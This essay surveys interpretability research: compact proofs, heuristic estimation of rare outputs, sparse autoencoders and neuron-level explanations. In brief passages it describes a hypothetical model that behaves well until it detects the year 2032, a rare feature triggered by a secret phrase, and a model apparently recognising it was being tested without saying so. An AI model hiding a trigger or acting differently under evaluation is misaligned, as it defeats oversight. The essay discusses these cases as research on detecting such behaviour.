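Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found gaps in both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the neurons carry out the multiplication. The coset account requires a neuron's numbers to cancel when there is a match, but many choices of numbers do that, and some would make a useless network. For example, if the numbers also nearly cancelled in many cases without a match, the neuron could rule out very little. The coset account also doesn't determine the neurons' outgoing weights, and it omits a constant that the network adds to each score.

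Wu and colleagues argue that the numbers come from a set of points that the group's matrices only rearrange. For three cards, the points would be the corners of the triangle. In a network trained on four cards, they formed a tetrahedron, and for five cards they are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Measuring the points along one fixed direction gives each place its value, and every neuron in the circuit uses the same direction. The circuit has one neuron, or several that act as one, for each pair of points.

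With three cards and the values 1, 0 and −1, this gives nine neurons, one for each combination of card and place. Up to scale, a neuron's outgoing weight is −1 for candidates that send its card to its place and ½ for all others. The nine activations always add up to 4. Every neuron with a weight of −1 for the right answer has an activation of 0, so the right answer scores ½ × 4 = 2. The other five candidates score 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1.

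This account also explains why networks learned one 4 × 4 representation much more often than another of the same size, which Chughtai and colleagues had found but could not explain. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs a set of only five points, and so 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs ten points and so 10² = 100 neurons.

They also proved that the numbers a neuron uses for x or for y have this form exactly when they have both properties the earlier teams had noticed. Each team had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how the neurons combine.

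### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test whether their account was better, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it works without checking every case.

The brute-force proof checks every case. For three cards, one runs the network on all 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of shuffles and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. But in the nine-neuron network, a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer. Anyone who knows this symmetry can run one pair, see that the right answer leads by 1.5, and conclude that it does so for all 36. For five cards, the symmetry reduces the number of runs from 14,400 to one.

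A trained network has this symmetry only approximately. Wu and colleagues therefore wrote a program, called a verifier, that takes the network's weights and an explanation and does the following:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. Calculate from the weights, for each pair of inputs, the most by which the real network's errors could reduce that lead.
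4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

The proportion of such pairs is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy. If the lead is 1.5 and the errors can reduce it by at most 1.2, the right answer must still score highest. If they might reduce it by 1.6, the verifier can't count that pair, even if the network gets it right. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is false, so nobody can raise it by asserting that the network is accurate. A false explanation usually leads to an idealised network far from the real one, and so to a weak guarantee.

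A proof is good if its guarantee is close to the true accuracy and it takes few calculations. Anyone can guarantee an accuracy of at least 0% with no work, and researchers call a bound vacuous if it is no better than this.

### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues developed the method on small transformers that pick out the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They trained 151 from different random starts. These networks pay more attention to larger numbers, with each increase of 1 multiplying the attention by about 3.4, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. The averages for three of them were as follows:

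| Proof | What it uses | Guaranteed accuracy | Calculations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Cubic | The network's division into three paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also how attention grows with the size of a number | 70.2% | 2 million |

The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million. For the cubic proof, Gross and colleagues showed that if a network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more varied ones. The number of cases is then on the order of 64³ instead of 64⁴. The sub-cubic proof saves more work by treating every number well below the largest as if it were the worst case among them.

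Such shortcuts weaken the guarantee because a proof must hold in the worst case for whatever is left unexamined. Taking the worst case for two parts of the network separately may combine cases that could never occur together. Gross and colleagues used a trick to reduce this problem, and without it the sub-cubic guarantee fell from 70.2% to 34.9%.

Some of the short proofs assume that attention depends only on the size of a number. Among the 151 networks, those that fit this assumption more closely tended to get better guarantees from proofs of the same length. The relationship was moderate, explaining 41% of the variance for the proof strategy where it was clearest, but it is still useful evidence that the method favours true explanations as well as short ones.

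### The verdict on the group networks

Wu and colleagues applied their verifiers to 100 networks trained on five cards. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average and gave the exact accuracy, about 100%. The verifier based on the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The verifier based on sets of points took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but its guarantee was 0% for about half of them.

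In many of the networks where the proof failed, the neurons did not all use the same direction, or some pairs of points had no neuron. Leaving out the networks with either fault raised the average guarantee from 50.4% to 91.7%. Only the failed proofs showed Wu and colleagues that they did not understand these networks. All 100 networks had the properties that the earlier teams had described, so checking for those properties would not have revealed the problem.

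Interventions might not have revealed it either. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' experiments on a network to which the coset account could not apply, and got results in the same direction as before. So although the experiments could have refuted the account, the fact that it passed them was only weak evidence for it.

A vacuous guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false, though. The guarantee also depends on how someone turns the informal explanation into a verifier, and Wu and colleagues admit that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions in their verifier for cosets. It seems fairest to call the coset account incomplete. The claim that the neurons multiply matrices is harder to defend, since the new account explains the same scores without that step.

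### Certifying without explaining

A tight, short proof need not explain anything. Cryptographers can make some zero-knowledge proofs, which hide the reasons why a statement is true, very quick to check. Someone could run a network on every input and then issue a certificate of its accuracy that is both tighter and shorter than Wu and colleagues' proof. Such certificates depend on cryptographic assumptions and still require the brute-force run, but they would be just as short for a network that had memorised every answer, so shortness alone is not a sign of understanding. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) holds that a useful bound generally requires a causal-mechanistic explanation. That is plausible for proofs that exploit a network's structure, as the proof from symmetry does, but it isn't true of every way to certify a result.

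The method also needs an exact definition of success. Finding the largest of four numbers has one, but nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show an apple, so it is unclear what one would prove about CLIP and the paper label. One could prove something about a fixed collection of labelled photographs, but the proof would apply only to those photographs.

### When errors pile up

The biggest practical obstacle is that small errors add up. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the upper bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. The real errors mostly cancel out, but there may be no short explanation for why they do. Gross and colleagues suspect that this is common.

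Depth makes the problem worse. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds 0.01 of its own. After ten layers, the provable limit on the error is 0.01 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 10, even if the real error never exceeds 0.05.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to extend compact proofs to language models. Researchers had written every earlier proof by hand for a particular network and task. The paper shows how one could in principle derive a proof from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activations at many layers with a single list of features. The proof tracks the error from layer to layer, much as in the example above. Part of the error arises because the proof treats each neuron as if only the strongest feature mattered, when several features affect the same neuron.

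In a model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature supplied on average only 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. The researchers then penalised overlap between features while training the crosscoder. After this change, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the tested layer's performance, up from 10%. They could prove a useful bound for a single layer of neurons, but their bounds for the whole model were still vacuous.

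### Estimates instead of guarantees

Perhaps it is a mistake to demand a guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for arguments about what typically happens, an approach that the Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, has pursued for years. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) propose estimating quantities by assuming that things are unrelated until someone points out a connection. If A and B each happen half the time, the first estimate for both happening together is a quarter. If someone then shows that A always brings about B, the estimate rises to a half. They call this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. Unlike a proof, it can be shown wrong by new information, but making one doesn't require assuming that every error combines in the worst way.

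Using a model's structure to estimate the probability of a rare failure can be much more efficient than random testing. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe occurs only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ trials to detect the catastrophe, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million trials in total.

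The centre's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, that would let a suitable algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as well as random testing in the same time. The algorithm must be "mechanistic", a term the centre has not managed to define exactly. Roughly, its estimate must never rely on untested cases resembling tested ones. Suppose the default estimate for a network's average output is 0, and 100 of its million possible inputs are tested and all give 1. Random testing would give an estimate of 1. A mechanistic algorithm would give 0.0001, because it would still count every untested input as 0. It could give 1 only if it had an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

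An explanation could state the average without explaining it, so the centre requires it to help with randomly chosen questions about the network, which a single stored answer couldn't do. The explanation need not make sense to people and may be as large and as hard to follow as the network, so Wilkenfeld would hardly count it as giving understanding. It could still be used to answer questions about how often the network does something and what makes it do so.

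By the end of 2025, the centre had algorithms of this kind that competed with random testing on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, then did better than random testing on neural networks with random weights. Their algorithm calculates the average output layer by layer, without running any inputs through the network. It tracks averages, how neurons vary together and, in its more precise versions, departures from a bell curve. For example, if a neuron's total input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output after the cut-off at zero is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40.

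They proved that for networks of fixed depth with certain smooth activation functions, the method can reach a small enough target error faster than random testing, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient. Its advantage was greatest for rare outputs, which matter most for safety. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary tests might never trigger the bad behaviour.

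A network with random weights has learned nothing, however, so there is little in it to explain. These results are more useful as a baseline. On the centre's view, if a trained network's average output is far from what the method predicts for random weights, some structure must account for the difference, and that structure needs explaining. Results for trained language models are less impressive so far. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a method based on these ideas estimated rare outputs of small language models better than random testing did, but no better than methods that search for inputs that trigger those outputs.

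The conjecture is also hard to refute. When a heuristic argument gives a bad estimate, one can always say that there is a better argument that nobody has found yet. Because the conjecture limits the explanation's length, it could in principle be refuted by proving that no short explanation exists, but that would be very difficult.

Finding the explanation is a separate problem. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying the finished network would be hopeless. The centre therefore wants to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* gives a reason for optimism. Training does discover when to replace separate facts about falling apples and pears with a general rule,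 though one might equally have doubted that it could. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* would prefer a less ambitious programme that checks and improves the assumptions researchers already make when they analyse models.

The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the centre does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

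## Scoring sparse autoencoders as explanations

Nobody has yet proved a useful bound for a whole language model, so researchers have to judge explanations of these models less formally. Many of these explanations come from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess this method and three others using their Explanatory Virtues Framework, a list of properties that they think make an explanation more likely to be true.

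### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The standard example was a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

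The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of possible activations. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent French text by the direction (1, 0), legal text by (−0.5, 0.87) and computer code by (−0.5, −0.87). A French contract might produce the activations 2 × (1, 0) + 2 × (−0.5, 0.87) = (1, 1.74). The two features can be identified only from both numbers together. If all three features were equally present, they would cancel out to (0, 0), the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once.

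A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features. It approximates a list of activations x as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + … + zₘdₘ,

where each d is a direction in the dictionary and each z states how strongly that item is present. An encoder computes the z values from x, and a decoder multiplies them by their directions and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₘ).

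The first term is the error, and the second is a penalty that pushes most of the z values to zero. The dictionary is usually many times larger than the layer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 items for a layer with 2,304 activations in the language model Gemma 2 2B. After training, a person or another language model reads the passages that activate an item most strongly and gives it a label. Early autoencoders had items for DNA sequences and legal terminology.

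A sparse autoencoder lists the features a layer represents on a given input, but it doesn't explain how the network computed those features or what later layers do with them.

The method also assumes that features are directions and that few are present at once. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when it depends on a theory the observer already holds. A sparse autoencoder is theory-laden in a strong sense, because it produces a short list of directions whatever the network is doing. Suppose a layer places the twelve hours of a clock around a circle. An autoencoder can give each hour its own dictionary item, so every input needs only one. That description is accurate and very sparse, but it hides the circle, which was the key to understanding the network that learned to add.

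Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, defend the use of sums by arguing that people need them. A dictionary of 25,000 features contains more than 300 million pairs, and nobody could learn how each pair interacts. They therefore require that people can understand several features together by understanding each separately, which they call independent additivity. This gives us good reason to hope that networks work this way, but no evidence that they do.

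### The virtues as formulas

Ayonrinde and Jaburi take their explanatory virtues from Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, David Deutsch's account of good explanations, and Hempel's emphasis on laws. In the formulas below, E is the explanation, x₁ to xₙ are the observations it was built to fit, x is all of those observations, and y is new data.

- Accuracy is P(x | E), the probability that the explanation gives to the observations.
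- Precision is the average of log P(x | E) over possible observations. It is meant to reward explanations that rule a lot out.
- Co-explanation is log [P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]. It measures how much better the explanation accounts for the observations together than one at a time.
- Unification is the average of co-explanation over possible observations.
- Simplicity has three forms. Parsimony is the number of things the explanation posits, conciseness is its length in bits, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that would produce it.
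- Fruitfulness is P(y | E), the probability it gives to observations that nobody had when they devised it.
- Falsifiability is one of the four conditions they already set for an explanation to count at all.
- An explanation is hard to vary if it is a local maximum of log P(x | E) − k(E), where k is a measure of complexity.
- An explanation is nomological if it appeals to general laws or principles.

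They add a few more, such as internal consistency and prior probability. When choosing between explanations that qualify, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

Suppose an explanation gives each of two observations a probability of 0.5 and gives both together a probability of 0.4. If the observations were independent, their joint probability would be 0.25, so the explanation's co-explanation is log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits. If the joint probability were only 0.1, the co-explanation would be about −1.32 bits, because each observation would make the other less likely.

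### Do the formulas match the virtues?

Co-explanation cannot distinguish between explanations that predict every observation with certainty. If an explanation gives each observation a probability of 1, it also gives them a joint probability of 1, so its co-explanation is log 1, which is 0. The clock algorithm and a table of all 12,769 sums both predict every answer of a perfectly trained adding network with certainty, so both score 0, even though the algorithm derives every answer from one rule and the table doesn't connect the answers. Unification is an average of co-explanation, so it has the same defect, and only simplicity favours the algorithm.

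The formula for precision can even give a vaguer explanation a higher score. An explanation that gives heads a probability of 0.9 is riskier than one that gives it 0.5, so it should count as more precise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe precision as the average log-probability one would expect if the explanation were true. Calculated that way, the 0.9 explanation scores −0.47 bits and the 0.5 explanation scores −1 bit, which is the right order. But their formula averages over possible observations without specifying how likely each is. If heads and tails count equally, the 0.9 explanation scores −1.74 bits, lower than the 0.5 explanation, which still scores −1.

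Deutsch illustrates being hard to vary with two explanations of winter. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is away in the underworld. The myth falsely implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and one could replace any of its characters without changing that prediction. In the modern explanation, which is that the Earth's axis is tilted, every detail matters, and the details also imply that the hemispheres have opposite seasons.

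The formula captures only part of this idea, because a local maximum can be nearly flat or very steep. Suppose any small edit to one explanation lowers its score by 0.01 bits, while any small edit to another lowers it by 50 bits. Both are hard to vary by the definition, but only the second is hard to vary in Deutsch's sense. The rubric in the same paper is closer to the idea, since its criterion is whether small changes would make an explanation perform much worse. The formula also measures fit to the original observations, whereas the argument for it concerns success with new ones.

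If k(E) is the length of E in bits, log₂ P(x | E) − k(E) is the negative of the total description length used in the minimum description length principle. An explanation is then hard to vary when no small edit would shorten the total description. This requirement is sensible, but it combines accuracy with simplicity instead of adding a separate virtue.

An appendix proposes a way to detect ad hoc additions, which people make only to save a theory from awkward data. The measure is P(H) − P(H | E, B), where H is the addition, E is the theory and B is background knowledge. It is positive only when the theory and background knowledge make H less probable. An arbitrary addition unrelated to either would score zero, even though that is exactly what most people mean by ad hoc.

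### The ratings

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rated methods as good, moderate or poor according to how far each takes a virtue into account, but they did not calculate the quantities above for any real explanation of a network. Besides sparse autoencoders, they rated circuits, compact proofs and clustering. Clustering sorts inputs or activations into groups and treats the model's behaviour on a typical member of a group as a guide to the rest of that group.

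They rated clustering poor at tracing causes from beginning to end, autoencoders moderate, and circuits and proofs good. For being hard to vary, they rated clustering and autoencoders moderate and proofs good. For appealing to laws, they rated proofs moderate and everything else poor. They think circuits also do badly on unification and co-explanation, because researchers usually study one circuit at a time and don't ask how circuits combine. Autoencoders do slightly better here because a single dictionary has to represent all the activations at a layer.

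They give two reasons for doubting that sparse autoencoders are hard to vary. A dictionary item may help rebuild the activations but have almost no effect on what the model does, so one could change it without affecting the explanation of the model's behaviour. Researchers also tend to enlarge the dictionary, or allow more items to be active, without a clear reason.

Compact proofs rate highest, but the comparison isn't quite fair. A proof tests an explanation that somebody found by another method, perhaps by tracing a circuit, so rating proofs against circuits partly compares a test with what it tests. The ratings also don't measure how widely a method works. An autoencoder can describe a layer of a large language model, while proofs have so far given useful guarantees only for small networks or single layers.

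### Counting bits instead of features

Standard autoencoders measure simplicity by parsimony, since training favours using few dictionary items at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose conciseness instead. They imagine sending a layer's activations to a friend as a list of z values, together with the decoder that turns these back into activations. One has to send the decoder only once, so with a large dataset nearly all the cost lies in the z values. If L₀ items are active out of D, and each value needs B bits, the message for one token takes at most about

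L₀(B + log₂ D) bits,

because one has to say which items are active as well as how strongly. A published autoencoder for GPT-2 has about 65 of its 25,000 items active at a time. With 7 bits per value, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly would take 768 × 7 = 5,376.

An enormous dictionary, with an entry for every possible passage of 128 tokens, could represent each set of activations with a single active item. It would be ideal by the standard of sparsity, but nobody would learn anything from it. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that it would need 13,993 bits per token. Their formula gives only about 2,006, apparently because they multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding it. At 2,006 bits, the ordinary autoencoder still has the shortest message, but by a smaller margin, and it reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other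 two codes reproduce all of it. The better argument against the enormous dictionary is the number of bits needed to send the dictionary itself, which the formula leaves out.

Optimising for sparsity also encourages autoencoders to split features unnecessarily. Suppose one passage in ten is French and one in ten is legal, independently of each other. With one feature for each, an average of 0.2 features are active per passage. Adding a third feature for French legal text, and using the other two only for passages that are just French or just legal, lowers the average to 0.19 and reproduces the same activations. The split therefore always improves sparsity, but it doesn't always shorten the description. Here the three features take 0.95 bits per passage, while the original two take 0.94. If nine-tenths of the French passages were legal, the three features would take 0.60 bits and the split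 would be worthwhile.

Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes, all with the same reconstruction error, on images of handwritten digits. The sparsest autoencoder had features that looked like whole digits copied from the dataset, while the least sparse had small fragments and dots. The autoencoder with the shortest description had features for pen strokes that could belong to several digits, which is roughly how a person would describe handwriting.

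*Evaluating Explanations* says this change "solved" three problems: unwanted splitting, the choice of dictionary size, and the lack of a unique explanation. That goes beyond the evidence. The original paper claims only that description length may avoid such problems, and its only trained example is the handwritten digits. Two dictionaries can also have equally short descriptions, just as small networks can have several equally simple circuits.

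### Random dictionaries and practical uses

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by making artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They placed 3,200 features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at a time, and gave four types of autoencoder the correct values for the total number of features and the number present at a time. When all the features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them. Another recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in the activations.

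They then made some features much rarer than others, as in real text. All four types accounted for 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. This is worrying for anyone who uses the method to look for dangerous behaviour, because a feature that responds only to a secret phrase would be very rare.

With a real model there is no list of correct features to compare against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore compared fully trained autoencoders with three partly random versions: one with a fixed random dictionary, one with a fixed random encoder, and one whose dictionary directions could move only about 37° from their random starting points. The partly random versions did nearly as well on the standard tests, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a label fits an item, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts,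 and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour.

None of these versions was entirely random, because each learned whatever was not fixed. Even 37° allows many different directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. The result therefore doesn't prove that trained autoencoders find nothing real, but it makes these scores poor evidence that they do. The argument from miracles has the same problem, because it depends on success being unlikely without the right features, and success on these tests seems quite likely without them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that have given plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

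Practical uses are a better test, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on other tasks as a form of fruitfulness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that sparse dictionaries have helped researchers steer and compare models, but that methods trained on labelled examples often do better. The advantage of those methods matters less when researchers don't know what to look for and so have no labels.

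Large research teams have meanwhile changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with direct practical value. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from breaking networks down into components to investigating misbehaviour in current models. Neither change refutes sparse autoencoders. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. For example, models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.

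A newer tool replaces the sparse dictionary with ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the tool helped them find cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so, and other methods supported the finding. The tool doesn't require features to be sparse directions, but it does depend on words being able to convey what an activation contains. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activation, and doesn't directly reward them for being true.

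### Were neurons the right units after all?

The case for dictionaries depended on the claim that neurons are hard to interpret. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one hypothesis to explain the polysemantic neurons we observe. A network might have no more features than neurons and place them along directions that don't line up with the neurons, like the two-unit network that rotated its inputs by 20°.

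Arora and colleagues found that researchers had also been measuring neurons at the wrong point. A layer's neurons compute activations, which a matrix then mixes into the layer's output. Earlier comparisons with autoencoders had used this output. Arora and colleagues used the activations, where each number still belongs to one neuron, and got circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's importance, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough for a nearly faithful and complete circuit for matching verbs to subjects, which is as sparse as a circuit built from autoencoder features. In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons supplied the intermediate step, the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

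Cammarata (2026) goes much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata helped discover the original examples of superposition in InceptionV1 and now thinks they were misread. One of them seemed to show the network storing a car feature across several dog neurons for later neurons to recover, but on re-examination, no later neuron recovered it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata also thinks that the famous cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape found in both cats and cars.

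In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, and he treats the two separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. He attributes most apparent mixtures of jobs to how neurons grow in training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

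These percentages depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what counts as a single job. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the essay a working hypothesis. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work inside. Hilton's objection is compatible with Cammarata's main claim, since one could know what every neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons work together.

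Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-wrote. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They also used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons. Another model could tell from a description alone, with 95% accuracy, whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. They also passed a harder test, writing new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the kind of prediction about new data that fruitfulness requires. They also found that some neurons really are polysemantic.

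Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospels, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute one concept in one passage and an unrelated one in another.

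In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tried using neurons for safety work. Their method required no training, but it steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on examples.

Neurons do less well on simplicity. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the proportion of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A list of 286,000 active neurons is a long explanation of one token, even if every neuron has a clear meaning. Arora and colleagues showed that a circuit for a single behaviour can be far smaller, presumably because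 most of those neurons are doing other things.

### Do features still have to be posited?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compared features with subatomic particles on the assumption that researchers can't observe features directly and have to infer them. If most features correspond to single neurons, the comparison is much weaker, because a neuron is one of the numbers we could already read from the network's file. A neuron also meets the ontic condition without further argument, whereas an item in an autoencoder's dictionary might exist only in the autoencoder.

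However, the word "feature" can refer to two things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* separates the vehicle of a representation, the part of the network that carries it, from the content, what that part represents. If Cammarata is right, many vehicles are directly visible, but their contents still aren't. For years, researchers could see every activation of the cat-and-car neuron but still described it as an arbitrary mixture. They still have to infer whether it represents a V shape or cats and cars, and the answer depends on what later neurons do with its output.

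Judgements about neurons therefore depend on theory too. In 2023, a rater gave the median neuron in a small language model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an automated study at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of another model's neurons were interpretable. Cammarata's figure of 90% reflects different models and better tools, but also a willingness to treat "iy" and "do it yourself" as parts of one function. Someone who disagreed would count the same neuron differently.

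*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* questions whether there is one correct way to divide a network. Feature splitting looks like a failure only if a network has a fixed set of true features. Biologists describe an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, depending on their purpose, without asking which are its real parts. Similarly, a single feature for legal text and separate features for contracts and statutes could both be correct. Some divisions are still unhelpful for almost any purpose, such as cutting a network into four equal blocks.

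Some quantities emerge only from many neurons together, so they will not appear in any list of neurons. The product of two cosines in the adding network is one example. Shone and Dunlap also found that one usually has to change many neurons before a language model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Explaining these cases still requires proposing a quantity that the neurons carry together and testing it by intervening on all of them.

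## Explaining single decisions, and how hard that is to compute

Many people who want a model explained care about a single decision rather than the model's neurons. If a classifier refuses someone a loan, for example, that person wants to know why. Computer scientists have defined exactly what counts as an answer to such questions and proved how much computing it can take to find one.

### One refused loan

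Suppose a model gives applicants 2 points for having a steady income, 1 for owning a home, 1 for having a guarantor and 0 for being married, and approves anyone with at least 3 points. Ana is married but has no steady income, home or guarantor, so the model rejects her.

A sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. If f is the model and x is Ana's application, a set of questions S gives a sufficient reason when

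f(x_S; z) = f(x) for every z,

where (x_S; z) combines Ana's answers to the questions in S with any answers z to the rest. "No steady income" is a sufficient reason, because the other questions are worth only 2 points between them. "No home and no guarantor" is another, because an income is also worth only 2. Neither half of that second reason is enough alone, since someone without a home can still reach 3 points with an income and a guarantor. Both reasons are therefore minimal, meaning that no part of them would do, but "no steady income" is the smallest.

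A contrastive reason is a set of inputs whose values could be changed to reverse the decision. To reverse hers, Ana would need an income and a home, or an income and a guarantor. Every contrastive reason shares an input with every sufficient reason, since otherwise the decision could be reversed with a sufficient reason still in place. A contrastive reason is more useful to Ana if she wants to know what to do next. A lawyer who suspects the bank of discriminating against married people might prefer a sufficient reason, which shows that the model would have refused Ana even if she were single.

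### What the listener already knows

Ana knows that she has no steady income, so telling her this may not explain much. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, make explanation depend on what the listener knows. They start from a causal model and the set K of situations that the listener considers possible. A fact explains an outcome relative to K if it meets four conditions:

1. The outcome occurs in every situation in K, so the listener already knows that it happened.
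2. In every situation in K where the fact holds, it is a sufficient cause of the outcome. Roughly, changing the fact would change the outcome, at least if one also set certain other variables to suitable values.
3. No part of the fact meets the second condition.
4. The fact holds in some situations in K but not in all of them, so the listener considers it possible but doesn't yet know it.

"No steady income" explains the refusal to a bank clerk who knows the scoring rule but hasn't read Ana's application. It fails the fourth condition for Ana, who doesn't know the rule. Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include part of the causal model, so hers can include the rule. In one of their examples, Mr Johansson's years in asbestos manufacturing explain his lung cancer to someone who didn't know about them, but someone who did needs to hear how asbestos is linked to cancer.

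This is a good answer to van Fraassen, because the listener's knowledge determines what is news to them but not what causes what. Like Woodward's account, it handles the flagpole example. But someone still has to choose the variables. Halpern and Pearl describe a television that sometimes loses its picture for unknown reasons. In their first model, some of these failures have no explanation, but if we add a variable for the unknown cause, that variable becomes an explanation. They compare this to attributing mysterious events to gods or naming a cluster of symptoms. Researchers who name a feature in a network can make the same mistake.

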